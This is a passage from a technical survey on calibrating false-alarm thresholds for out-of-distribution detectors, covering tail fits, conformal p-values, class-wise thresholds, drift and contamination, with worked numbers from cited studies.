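Rabinowitz and colleagues say their experience with extreme-value methods is one reason GHOST models whole classes with Gaussians. Extreme-value methods rely on a small share of extreme data, so a single outlier or mislabelled image can dominate the fit.

In the example, suppose one OOD input with a score of 23 has slipped into the calibration set. In a maximum likelihood fit to the top 500 scores, it raises the shape parameter from 0 to about 0.1 and the threshold from 11.5 to about 15.4. The false-alarm rate drops to a fiftieth of the nominal rate, and the detector catches 21% of OOD inputs instead of 32%. If the fit uses only the top 50 scores, the threshold rises to about 23 and the detector catches 10%. An engineer could find such an input by inspecting the highest calibration scores by hand, but deleting high scores automatically would shorten the tail,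 as in SPOT.

Dependence between inputs reduces the effective sample size. If 10,000 video frames come in runs of ten near-identical ones, the top 500 scores contain only about 50 separate events, and the standard error of ξ is 0.14 instead of 0.045. Belzile and Davison describe the traditional remedy of keeping only the highest value in each cluster. The fit then describes cluster maxima, so an engineer has to convert the result to get a false-alarm rate per frame.

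### When extrapolation is worth the risk

Tail models are most useful when the target false-alarm rate is too low to measure on the calibration set. The next table compares them with counting on the 10,000 exponential scores, with the tail models again fitted to the top 500. The standard errors are in score units, and an error of 0.25 in the threshold changes the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 1.3.

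| Nominal rate | Scores expected above the threshold | Standard error, counting | Standard error, tail fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | not possible | 1.30 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tail fit gains almost nothing over counting, even though the exponential distribution fits this tail perfectly. With real scores, the fit's approximation error could easily outweigh the gain. At 0.1%, the choice between the two methods is closer. At 0.001%, counting can't locate the threshold, so the engineer has to collect more data, accept a higher false-alarm rate or extrapolate.

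An extrapolated threshold also cannot be checked until the detector has seen, in this case, at least 300,000 or so ID inputs, far more than the calibration set contained.

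## Thresholds without a distributional model

The empirical quantile threshold does not require fitting a distribution to the scores. With 1,000 calibration scores and a nominal rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works equally well whether they are Gaussian, skewed or heavy-tailed.

### The ranking argument

The method assumes only that the calibration scores and the score of a new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from one set of images. The scores of training images are not exchangeable with those of new images, because the network usually fits the training images better.

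With nine calibration scores and no ties, a new ID score is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks, so it exceeds all nine with probability 1/10. A detector that flags an input only if its score exceeds all nine therefore has a false-alarm rate of 10%, whatever distribution the scores follow.

The conformal p-value extends this to any n:

q̂(s) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

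This is the new score's rank, counted from the top, divided by n + 1. For an ID input every rank is equally likely, so

P(q̂ ≤ α) = ℓ/(n + 1) ≤ α, with ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flagging inputs with q̂ ≤ α is the same as flagging those that score above the ℓ-th highest calibration score. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate.

The added 1s count the new input itself, and they matter when the calibration set is small. With 100 scores and α = 1%, leaving them out means flagging every input that scores above the second-highest calibration score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 2/101, about twice the nominal rate.

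### One calibration set has one false-alarm rate

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. An engineer has only one calibration set, and its tenth-highest score may be unusually low or high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the realized false-alarm rate varies. For independent inputs and a continuous score, it follows the distribution

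Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ).

To see why, we can replace each calibration score with the true share of ID inputs that score higher. These shares are n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The share for the ℓ-th highest score is the realized false-alarm rate. It is also the ℓ-th smallest of the n draws, so it has exactly this Beta distribution regardless of the shape of the score distribution.

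For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, ℓ is 10 and the distribution is Beta(10, 991), with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and 46% give a rate above 1%. Relative to the nominal rate, the standard deviation is about 1/√(nα), which is 32% here and 10% with 10,000 scores. A Gaussian threshold with the same nominal rate gives a rate of 3.6% on exponential scores, and collecting more scores doesn't bring it closer to 1%.

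Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta law on photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. On each set they chose a threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, then measured the actual rate on the remaining images, roughly 520,000. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had nearly the parameters that theory predicts. The predicted standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so at this calibration size and nominal rate an engineer could ignore the difference between the guaranteed average rate and the realized rate.

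### Very low rates

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). If α is lower than that, ℓ is zero and the detector never raises an alarm. A threshold for such a low rate has to come from a tail model.

Even at the limit, the false-alarm rate for a single calibration set can be well above the average. With 1,000 scores and the threshold at the highest one, the rate averages 0.1%, but it exceeds 0.3% in one calibration set out of twenty. The next table gives the number of calibration scores needed for different purposes. The third column assumes that the threshold is the highest score.

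| Nominal rate | For the average guarantee | For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher | For a standard deviation of 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 300,000 | 10 million |

To be 95% sure of keeping the false-alarm rate below 1% with 299 scores, as in the third column, the engineer must use a stricter threshold, whose average false-alarm rate is 0.33%. This threshold will miss more OOD inputs.

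### Confidence in the calibration set at hand

The Beta law also gives a way to set a stricter threshold. Reehorst and Schniter search for the largest ℓ at which the realized false-alarm rate stays at or below α with probability 1 − δ. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the search selects the 2nd-highest of 100 scores, the 41st-highest of 1,000 or the 472nd-highest of 10,000. The average rates are 2.0%, 4.1% and 4.7%, so with 1,000 scores or more, the extra confidence puts the average less than one percentage point below the 5% target.

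This works for one nominal rate chosen in advance. An engineer who first looks at the results for many thresholds and then picks one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true and the counted false-alarm rates differ at every threshold by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 scores and 95% confidence, the DKW margin is 1.4 percentage points. This is small for a threshold that flags half of all ID inputs but too large to be useful at a nominal rate of 1%, because even a threshold that no calibration score exceeds could have a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. For a 1% threshold fixed in advance, the Beta law gives a margin of only about 0.17 points. Reducing the DKW margin to 0.1 points would require 1.8 million scores.

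Bates and colleagues therefore look for bounds that are tighter for small p-values. They replace the p-value i/(n + 1) by a larger number bᵢ. The bᵢ have to satisfy

P( U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁, …, U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where U₍₁₎ to U₍ₙ₎ are n uniform draws in ascending order. These are again the true shares of ID inputs above each calibration score. If none of them exceeds its bound, the corrected p-values are valid at every threshold simultaneously. The term for this is calibration-conditional validity.

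The table below compares three choices of bᵢ for n = 1,000 and δ = 10%. The Simes correction comes from an inequality for ordered uniform draws, and the asymptotic correction scales its margin to the standard deviation at each rank. The second column gives the bound for a single rank chosen in advance.

| Uncorrected p-value | One rank only | Simes | Asymptotic | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.46% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
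| 1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |

(Bates and colleagues put the DKW value for the smallest p-value above 10%, but their formula gives 4.0%.)

To keep the false-alarm rate below 1% with 90% confidence, the Beta search uses the 6th-highest score as the threshold and the Simes correction uses the 4th-highest, while the DKW bound doesn't allow any alarms. But the Simes correction remains too conservative at higher rates. At a nominal 5%, its average false-alarm rate never exceeds about 3.75%, however large the calibration set is. The asymptotic correction becomes efficient as the calibration set grows, but its guarantee is only approximate at any finite size. Bates and colleagues prefer a version that takes the smaller of the two corrections at each rank and uses simulation to adjust the asymptotic part until the joint guarantee holds.

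Novello and colleagues applied this simulated correction to published benchmarks at 99% confidence. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, with similar-looking OOD images, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs rose from 53.6% to 55.8%. The corrected AUROCs were mostly one to two points below the usual ones. The correction doesn't change the scores or how they rank inputs. It only allows for an unlucky sample of ID test images, and treats the OOD images as fixed. At false-alarm rates near 50%, the plain DKW bound would have been tighter, with a margin of about 1.6 points for 10,000 images.

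### Testing many inputs at once

When people have to investigate every alarm, they may care more about what share of alarms are false than about what share of ID inputs trigger one. In the example where one input in a thousand is OOD, the false-alarm rate was 5%, but about 98% of the alarms were false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. The original guarantee requires independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are low, every new input tends to get a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate still stays at or below α on average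 under this kind of positive dependence.

Fisher's method, which tests whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, is less robust. For a batch of m inputs, it sums −2·log q̂ and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The correlation between the transformed p-values of two ID inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over the batch. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time on average, and for one calibration set in ten the rate exceeds 70%. With ten inputs and 1,000 calibration scores, the average rate is 5.1%, so the problem only affects large batches.

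Averages also hide the differences between users of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Bates and colleagues simulated many users, each with their own calibration set of at most 2,000 inputs. The users applied a version of the procedure that also estimates the share of ID inputs, with a nominal false discovery rate of 20%. The first two columns of figures give the rate that 90% of users stayed below.

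| Data | False discovery rate, uncorrected | Corrected | OOD inputs caught, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

Without the correction, the false discovery rate averaged between 18.7% and 20.2% on these four datasets, in line with the theoretical guarantee, but some users had noticeably higher rates by chance. The correction almost eliminates this problem. It loses very few detections where OOD inputs are easy to recognise, but most of them where OOD inputs are hard to recognise.

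The lower limit on p-values can also prevent detection. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 inputs with 1,000 calibration scores at a false discovery rate of 10%. The smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, is at most rα/m only if r is 10 or more. An OOD input therefore can't raise an alarm on its own, however extreme its score.

OOD inputs often come in clusters, such as attacks during particular hours. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses this by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. Learning the weights from the tested inputs breaks the exchangeability of the whole set, so the method pairs each tested input with a held-out ID input and gives both the same weight, computed so that swapping the two does not change it. This preserves exchangeability within each pair whose tested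 input is ID. The method then uses the held-out partners to estimate how many alarms to expect from ID inputs. If 100 tested inputs and 9 partners have weighted p-values that are below a cutoff and lower than that of the other member of their pair, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 9)/100, or 10%. The method controls the false discovery rate in finite samples, but it needs an extra ID input for every input tested.

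### Combining several scores

A detector may also compute several scores for one input. If it uses 11 independent scores, each with a threshold that 10% of ID inputs exceed, and flags an input when any score exceeds its threshold, it flags 69% of ID inputs. Applying a single threshold to the sum of the scores avoids this, but can miss an OOD input that raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, because the sum doesn't change.

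Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a conformal p-value for each of K scores and sort them. They flag the input if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

αi / (K·C), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.15%, or all eleven at most 1.7%. Given enough calibration inputs, the realized false-alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ. In this example 5,000 are enough for about 90% confidence if one adds up the separate failure probabilities. (The simpler condition in the paper would demand more.)

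Magesh and colleagues tested two network architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. The measured false-alarm rate stayed below the theoretical limit in all four cases, but it was close to the limit for the ResNet trained on house numbers and well below it for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. However, the networks were already trained, and the calibration images came from the same training sets. If the networks had seen these images, the calibration scores were probably too low, and the ranking argument doesn't strictly apply.

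Combining scores makes detection more even across OOD sources. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the energy score of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected 97% of images from one scene collection but only 42% of house-number images. Combined with Mahalanobis distances and a score based on correlations between channels, it detected 95% to 98% of the images in each of the four OOD datasets.

Reehorst and Schniter take a different route and turn each score into an empirical z-value. With the sign set so that high means suspicious, this is

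z = Φ⁻¹(share of training scores below the new score).

A score that exceeds 97.7% of the training scores becomes z = 2. If training and new ID scores have the same distribution, the z-values of ID inputs follow a standard Gaussian almost exactly, however skewed the original scores were. Their detector then adds up

z̃·(z − z̃/2), with z̃ = max(z, ε),

over all scores, where ε is 0.25 (unrelated to Magesh and colleagues' ε). A z of 3 contributes 4.5, and a z of −3 subtracts only 0.8. The two would cancel in a plain sum, but here they leave 3.7.

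The formula comes from a likelihood ratio for independent Gaussians, but z-values computed from the same image are not independent. This would make a parametric threshold inaccurate. For example, if 24 jointly Gaussian z-values have pairwise correlations of 0.5, their sum divided by √24 has a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 1 under independence. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate under independence would then flag about 26% of ID inputs. Reehorst and Schniter avoid this error by computing a conformal p-value for the combined score on separate validation images. The false independence assumption can still hurt the ranking, but the false-alarm guarantee holds.

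Calibrating the combined score also seems the better general approach, because it accounts for the actual dependence between the scores, whereas Magesh and colleagues have to guard against the worst possible dependence. How the z-values or p-values are combined matters less. With 24 scores on CIFAR-10, Reehorst and Schniter's formula had an average AUROC of 96.8%, Fisher's method and a plain sum of z-values both had 96.7%, and using only the smallest p-value gave 95.5%.

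### A Gaussian model with a counted threshold

SITN, a detector by Bomatter and colleagues, is built on an explicit Gaussian model but keeps its false-alarm rate even when that model is wrong. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, a network that maps each image to a noise vector of the same size. If the flow were perfect, the elements of an in-distribution image's noise vector would be independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The vector for a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 elements, enough to test this on a single image.

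SITN computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted elements with Gaussian quantiles, so it detects a wrong mean, variance or shape. The second is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is 1 for independent Gaussian noise and larger if neighbouring elements are correlated.

Textbook cutoffs for such tests would be as fragile as the chi-squared threshold for Mahalanobis distances. If the flow leaves the variance of the elements 5% too high, a chi-squared test on the sum of their squares with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% flags about 35% of ID images. SITN instead converts each statistic to its empirical quantile among ID calibration images and uses the larger of the two quantiles as its score.

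The larger quantile needs its own threshold because, with two independent statistics, it exceeds 95% for almost 10% of ID images. Bomatter and colleagues therefore calibrate the combined score as well. An error in the flow shifts the statistics of calibration images and new ID images in the same way, so the ranking argument still holds. However, the error leads to more missed detections, because if ID images already look somewhat non-Gaussian, the threshold rises and an OOD image has to look even less Gaussian to exceed it.

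### A guarantee that covers only ID inputs

Exchangeability concerns only ID inputs, so the ranking argument does not limit how many OOD inputs a detector misses. A detector that assigns every image a random number satisfies exchangeability, but at α = 5% it flags only 5% of OOD inputs, the same rate as for ID inputs.

Some real detectors come close to this. In Reehorst and Schniter's tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a Mahalanobis detector caught 5.1% of the images from a scene collection and 4.3% of those from ImageNet. The combination of 24 scores caught over 95% of both. (They set the 5% directly on the ID test images, so these results compare the scores but don't test the guarantee.)

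The same score can also work well for one network and poorly for another. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) used only safe inputs to build detectors of unsafe inputs to language models. One of its scores had an AUROC of 93.7% on LLaMA3 8B but 76.2% on the smaller Qwen 1.5B. With enough safe calibration inputs, thresholds set by counting could give a 5% false-alarm rate for both models, but measuring how many unsafe inputs each detector misses requires unsafe examples.

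## Thresholds in use: classes, changing inputs and contaminated data

A calibration set reflects the ID inputs of one period and their proportions at the time. If the inputs or their proportions later change, new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, and a curve fitted to the old scores no longer describes the new ones. Fitted and counted thresholds therefore both lose their calibration.

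### One threshold for several classes

The ID scores of a classifier with K classes are a mixture, so the overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average,

overall rate = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(λ),

where wₖ is the share of class k among ID inputs and rₖ(λ) is the share of that class that scores λ or higher. A threshold that fixes the average at 5% can leave the class rates far apart.

Suppose 90% of ID inputs belong to class A, whose scores are exponential with mean 1, and 10% to class B, whose scores are exponential with mean 2. The pooled 5% threshold is 3.36.

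| Thresholds | False alarms, class A | False alarms, class B | Overall, 10% class B | Overall, 50% class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both: 3.36 | 3.5% | 18.7% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| One each: 3.0 and 6.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With a single threshold, the overall rate more than doubles when class B becomes as common as class A, even though neither class's scores change.

Separate thresholds also affect detection. If OOD scores are exponential with mean 10, the single threshold catches 71% of OOD inputs. Separate thresholds catch 74% of those that the classifier assigns to class A but only 55% of those it assigns to class B. Comparing each input with the threshold λₖ for its assigned class is equivalent to ranking inputs by S(x) − λₖ, so separate thresholds change the ranking as well as the false-alarm rate.

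*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured the spread on seven trained classifiers. The table shows four of them, with the negative of the largest logit as the anomaly score and a nominal rate of 5%. Classes here are those the classifier predicts.

| ID data | Classes | Lowest and highest class false-alarm rate, one threshold | OOD inputs missed, one threshold | OOD inputs missed, per-class thresholds |
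|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% and 8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0% and 24.1% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% and 16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% and 27.1% | 57% | 65% |

With a nearest-neighbour score, one class of traffic signs had a false-alarm rate of 67.5%. Some of the spread in false-alarm rates across ImageNet classes is due to chance. With 50 test images per class, the rates would have a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points even if every class had a true rate of 5%. The measured standard deviation was 4.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 images per class, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with a measured 1.9.

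Guarrera and colleagues also simulated random changes in class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the overall rate typically moved by about one percentage point. It stays between 2.5% and 8.8% as long as the rate for each class doesn't change, but an attacker can raise it to 8.8% by sending only images from the class with the highest rate.

Per-class thresholds brought the rates on CIFAR-10 to between 5.0% and 5.1%. Chance alone would spread the rates more widely on new images, so the thresholds were almost certainly set on the same images used to test them, which makes the test unfair. Guarrera and colleagues call the loss in detection slight, which is true for CIFAR-10 but hardly for ImageNet, where missed detections rose by 8 points.

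Rabinowitz and colleagues saw similar unevenness in classification, where accuracy varied greatly between classes as a shared threshold rejected more unknown inputs.

### Known lesions rejected as unknown

Rare classes are often the important ones in medical images. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each pixel of mouse liver images as healthy tissue or one of several known lesions. They used dying cells and staining artifacts as OOD inputs. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class, computed from normalized features.

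A single threshold that accepted 99% of all calibration pixels suited healthy tissue but rejected a large share of the known lesions. For the final comparison, Graf and colleagues tuned the nominal rate separately for each scheme.

| Thresholds | Nominal rate | Known lesions flagged as OOD | OOD pixels labelled as known lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 1.4% | 28.08% | 0.69% |
| One per class | 0.4% | 3.64% | 10.51% |

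Part of the difference comes from the lower nominal rate, which loosens the thresholds for every class. Both schemes labelled at most 0.2% of abnormal pixels as healthy on average, so the choice of scheme has little effect on whether the system detects a lesion and mainly affects whether it can classify it.

Even with per-class thresholds, the detector flagged known lesions at nine times the nominal rate. One likely reason is that Graf and colleagues set the thresholds partly on training images.

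### The cost of splitting the calibration set

Each class threshold is calibrated on fewer inputs than a pooled threshold, because it uses only the inputs from that class. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, study the same problem for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. With a pooled threshold meant to include the correct label 90% of the time, the sets included it for 89.8% of ImageNet photographs overall, but for only 50.8% of water jugs, compared with 99.2% of flamingos.

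The minimum calibration set size now applies to each class separately. At a nominal rate of 1%, each class needs 99 calibration inputs, which adds up to 99,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a class has fewer than 99, the detector never flags an input assigned to it.

Small classes above this minimum still get unreliable thresholds. With 10 calibration inputs and a nominal rate of 10%, the realized rate exceeds 20% in about one class out of nine. With 50 inputs and a nominal rate of 5%, the realized rate exceeds 10% in about 34 of 1,000 classes.

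As a compromise, Ding and colleagues use part of the calibration data to group classes with similar score quantiles, then set one threshold per group from the remaining data. Classes too rare to group get the pooled threshold. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but for each class only to the extent that the score distributions in its group match.

A detector also has to choose the threshold by the predicted class, because it doesn't know the true one. Suppose 95% of the ID images that a classifier labels "cat" are cats, which have a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, and the other 5% are dogs, which have a rate of 30%. The overall false-alarm rate for this label is then 5%. If dogs become ten times as common relative to cats, the overall rate rises to 12.8%. Per-class thresholds therefore protect against changing class frequencies only as far as the classifier is accurate.

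### When the ID scores themselves change

Scores within each class can drift even when class frequencies stay constant. If Gaussian ID scores rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold with a nominal rate of 5% gives 12.6% false alarms, and one with a nominal 0.135% gives 0.62%. These rates are 2.5 and 4.6 times the nominal ones, so drift, like a wrongly modelled tail, causes a larger relative error at strict thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors of prompts that try to bypass a language model's safeguards, and measures whether a threshold keeps its false-alarm rate on other harmless inputs.

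Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tested this on synthetic speech. They fitted Mahalanobis models to real recordings only and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out real speech. On test recordings from the same 2019 collection, the detector flagged 0.6% of real speech and 60% of fakes. On a 2021 collection with different sources, speech generators and audio compression, it flagged 20.2% of real speech and 74.8% of fakes. The false-alarm rate ranged from 18.5% to 25.3% depending on the compression format.

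Moving the threshold can bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but the detector then catches only 1.5% of fakes, compared with 69% at the same rate on the 2019 recordings. The shift also made the ranking worse, especially among the highest scores, and AUROC fell from 96.6% to 84.5%.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a milder effect across 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs flagged 19.4% of ID test inputs. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift, mostly in the variances of the features. Some of it probably arose because the network fits its training data more closely than new data, which a held-out calibration set would have accounted for.

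### Recalibrating on unlabelled inputs

When inputs drift, the threshold can be recomputed from recent inputs, but these may include OOD inputs. Niekurzak and colleagues mixed fakes into a stream of 2019 recordings and compared two ways of updating the threshold without labels.

One takes the 99th percentile of the whole stream. The other uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. It records how many MADs the 99th percentile lay above the median at calibration, then adds that many of the stream's MADs to the stream's median. This requires no particular distribution, but it assumes that drift shifts or stretches the ID scores without changing the shape of their distribution.

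| Share of fakes in the stream | Fakes caught, 99th percentile | Fakes caught, median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% |

If 5% of the stream is fake and most fakes score high, the top 1% of scores is almost all fakes, so the percentile falls within their range. The false-alarm rate drops to 0.13%, which could look like an improvement if nobody checks the detection rate. The median and MAD barely change until fakes make up a sizeable part of the stream.

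### ASAT: updating with human labels

Human labels avoid this confusion. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) use them in *ASAT* to update both the score and the threshold. Their method limits the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, typically to 5%. They call this share the false positive rate, but it is the rate of missed detections. ASAT tries to minimize false alarms within this limit but does not cap them.

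A person labels every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted ones. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to represent those that nobody checked. If people find 90 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and 2 in the sample of accepted ones, the estimated total is 100 and the estimated miss rate is 10%. ASAT then chooses the threshold with the fewest false alarms for which

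estimated miss rate + safety margin ≤ 5%.

After collecting enough new OOD examples, it also trains a small network on them to produce a better score. It switches to the new score only if that score accepts clearly more ID inputs than the old one.

ASAT starts with too few OOD examples to satisfy the condition, so it flags every input and its false-alarm rate is 100%. For a 5% failure probability and a grid of 1,000 possible thresholds, the theorem's margin falls below 5 percentage points only after about 33,000 OOD inputs. Yamada and colleagues used a smaller, heuristic margin in their experiments, which by the same calculation falls below that level after about 820 OOD inputs.

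The theorem assumes that the OOD distribution stays fixed and that the estimate uses only inputs collected after the current score was trained. The experiments also use earlier inputs, so they fall outside the guarantee. The measured miss rate still stayed below 5% as long as the OOD data did not change. With energy as the initial score, ASAT eventually accepted over 40% more ID images than a version that updated only the threshold.

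When Yamada and colleagues switched to OOD images that were harder to recognise, the miss rate temporarily exceeded the limit. The excess was larger for ASAT than for the threshold-only version because ASAT's score had specialized in the earlier OOD images. Estimating from a shorter window of recent inputs brought the miss rate back within the limit sooner but widened the margin. Drift in the ID inputs does not affect the limit on misses, though it can raise the false-alarm rate.

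### Self-poisoning

Other detectors adapt without labels by keeping a bank of inputs that they have classified as OOD. A new input that resembles those in the bank gets a higher anomaly score. Balachandran studied a type that adds a fixed share of the highest-scoring inputs from each batch. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector still adds ID inputs, and similar ID inputs then score higher in later batches.

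Let ρ be the share of ID inputs in the bank. In the experiments, the share of ID inputs among new additions was close to a straight line,

q(ρ) = a + bρ.

If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b), where additions have the same composition as the bank. The measured coefficients imply the following equilibria.

| OOD share of the stream | a | b | ID share of the bank at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
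| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The bank performs worst when OOD inputs are rare, as they usually are in practice. When OOD inputs made up at most 10% of the stream and arrived in bursts, AUROC was on average 16.3 points lower than for the same detector without updates. A repetition with new random seeds gave a drop of 11.4 points.

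Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares candidates for the bank with a fixed reserve of ID inputs, not with the bank itself, so earlier mistakes can't cause new ones. In the main experiments, ID inputs never made up more than 11.1% of its bank. The guarantee requires the reserve to be exchangeable with current ID inputs, so WARDEN doesn't solve the problem of drift. With a 10% false-alarm budget, its OOD detection rate was also a median of 11 percentage points lower than the original score's, so these tests give little reason to use a bank, even one that WARDEN keeps safe.

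### Why drift and contamination can look identical

Balachandran also proves a limit on every method that sets its threshold without labels. Suppose 10% of ID scores exceeded the threshold λ at calibration, matching the nominal rate, but 145 of the next 1,000 inputs score above it. This excess shows that something has changed, but it has at least two possible explanations.

- **Drift:** all 1,000 inputs are ID, and high scores have become more common among them. All 145 alarms are false.
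- **Contamination:** 950 inputs are ID and have the same score distribution as before, so 95 of them exceed λ. The other 50 are OOD, and their scores are distributed exactly like the ID scores above λ.

The argument then takes four steps.

1. The calibration data and the distribution of unlabelled scores are the same in both cases, so any method without labels chooses its threshold in the same way.
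2. In the drift case, a false-alarm rate of 10% allows only 100 alarms. The method has to raise the threshold until 100 of the 145 remain, or 69%.
3. In the contamination case, ID and OOD scores above λ have the same distribution. The higher threshold therefore keeps 69% of each and catches only 69% of the OOD inputs.
4. Someone with labels would have left the threshold at λ in the contamination case and caught all 50, with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%.

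In general, if a share π of the inputs is OOD in the contamination case, a method that keeps the false-alarm rate at α under drift can catch at most

α / [π + α(1 − π)]

of them. For α = 10%, the limit is 92% when π is 1% and 53% when π is 10%. Stricter thresholds suffer much more. At α = 1% and π = 5%, the limit is 17%.

This is a worst case. OOD inputs with scores far above any ID score would be easy to tell from drift. Labeling a few alarms also helps a lot, because about a third of the alarms are real in the contamination case, so ten chosen at random would all be false only 1.5% of the time.

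### A threshold that allows for contamination

Balachandran's method for unlabelled data, CDC, accepts this loss of detection in order to control false alarms. It takes a window of recent scores and an upper limit π_up on the share of OOD inputs among them. It then sets the threshold so that at most a share α(1 − π_up) of all inputs exceeds it. Even if every one of these inputs is ID, the false-alarm rate is at most

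α(1 − π_up) / (1 − π) ≤ α,

provided that the true OOD share π is no larger than π_up.

CDC also subtracts a margin for sampling error. With 4,000 scores, α = 10%, π_up = 5% and a confidence parameter of 5%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, so the detector flags the top 7.3% of the window instead of the top 9.5%. At α = 1%, the margin would prevent any alarms until the window held about 20,500 scores.

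The operator can set π_up by policy. This requires no assumption about OOD scores but fails if contamination exceeds the limit. CDC can also estimate π_up from p-values based on the old calibration set. Without drift or contamination, half of them should exceed 0.5. If only 1,900 of 4,000 do, the estimated OOD share is 1 − 1,900/2,000, or 5%, and CDC adds another margin to this. An upward drift in ID scores also reduces the number of large p-values, which makes the estimate too high, but an overestimate is safe.

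The estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs have ordinary scores, or if ID scores drift downwards. Balachandran's condition is that the shortfall of large p-values among ID inputs must at least offset the large p-values that OOD inputs contribute. Nobody can check this without labels. (Balachandran states that the condition fails in the contamination case above. But all OOD scores there lie in the top 10% of the old ID distribution, so none has a p-value above 0.5, and the condition holds.)

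In 1,695 tests with noticeable drift and at most 10% OOD inputs, CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a nominal rate of 10%. In the median test, CDC caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labelled ID data.

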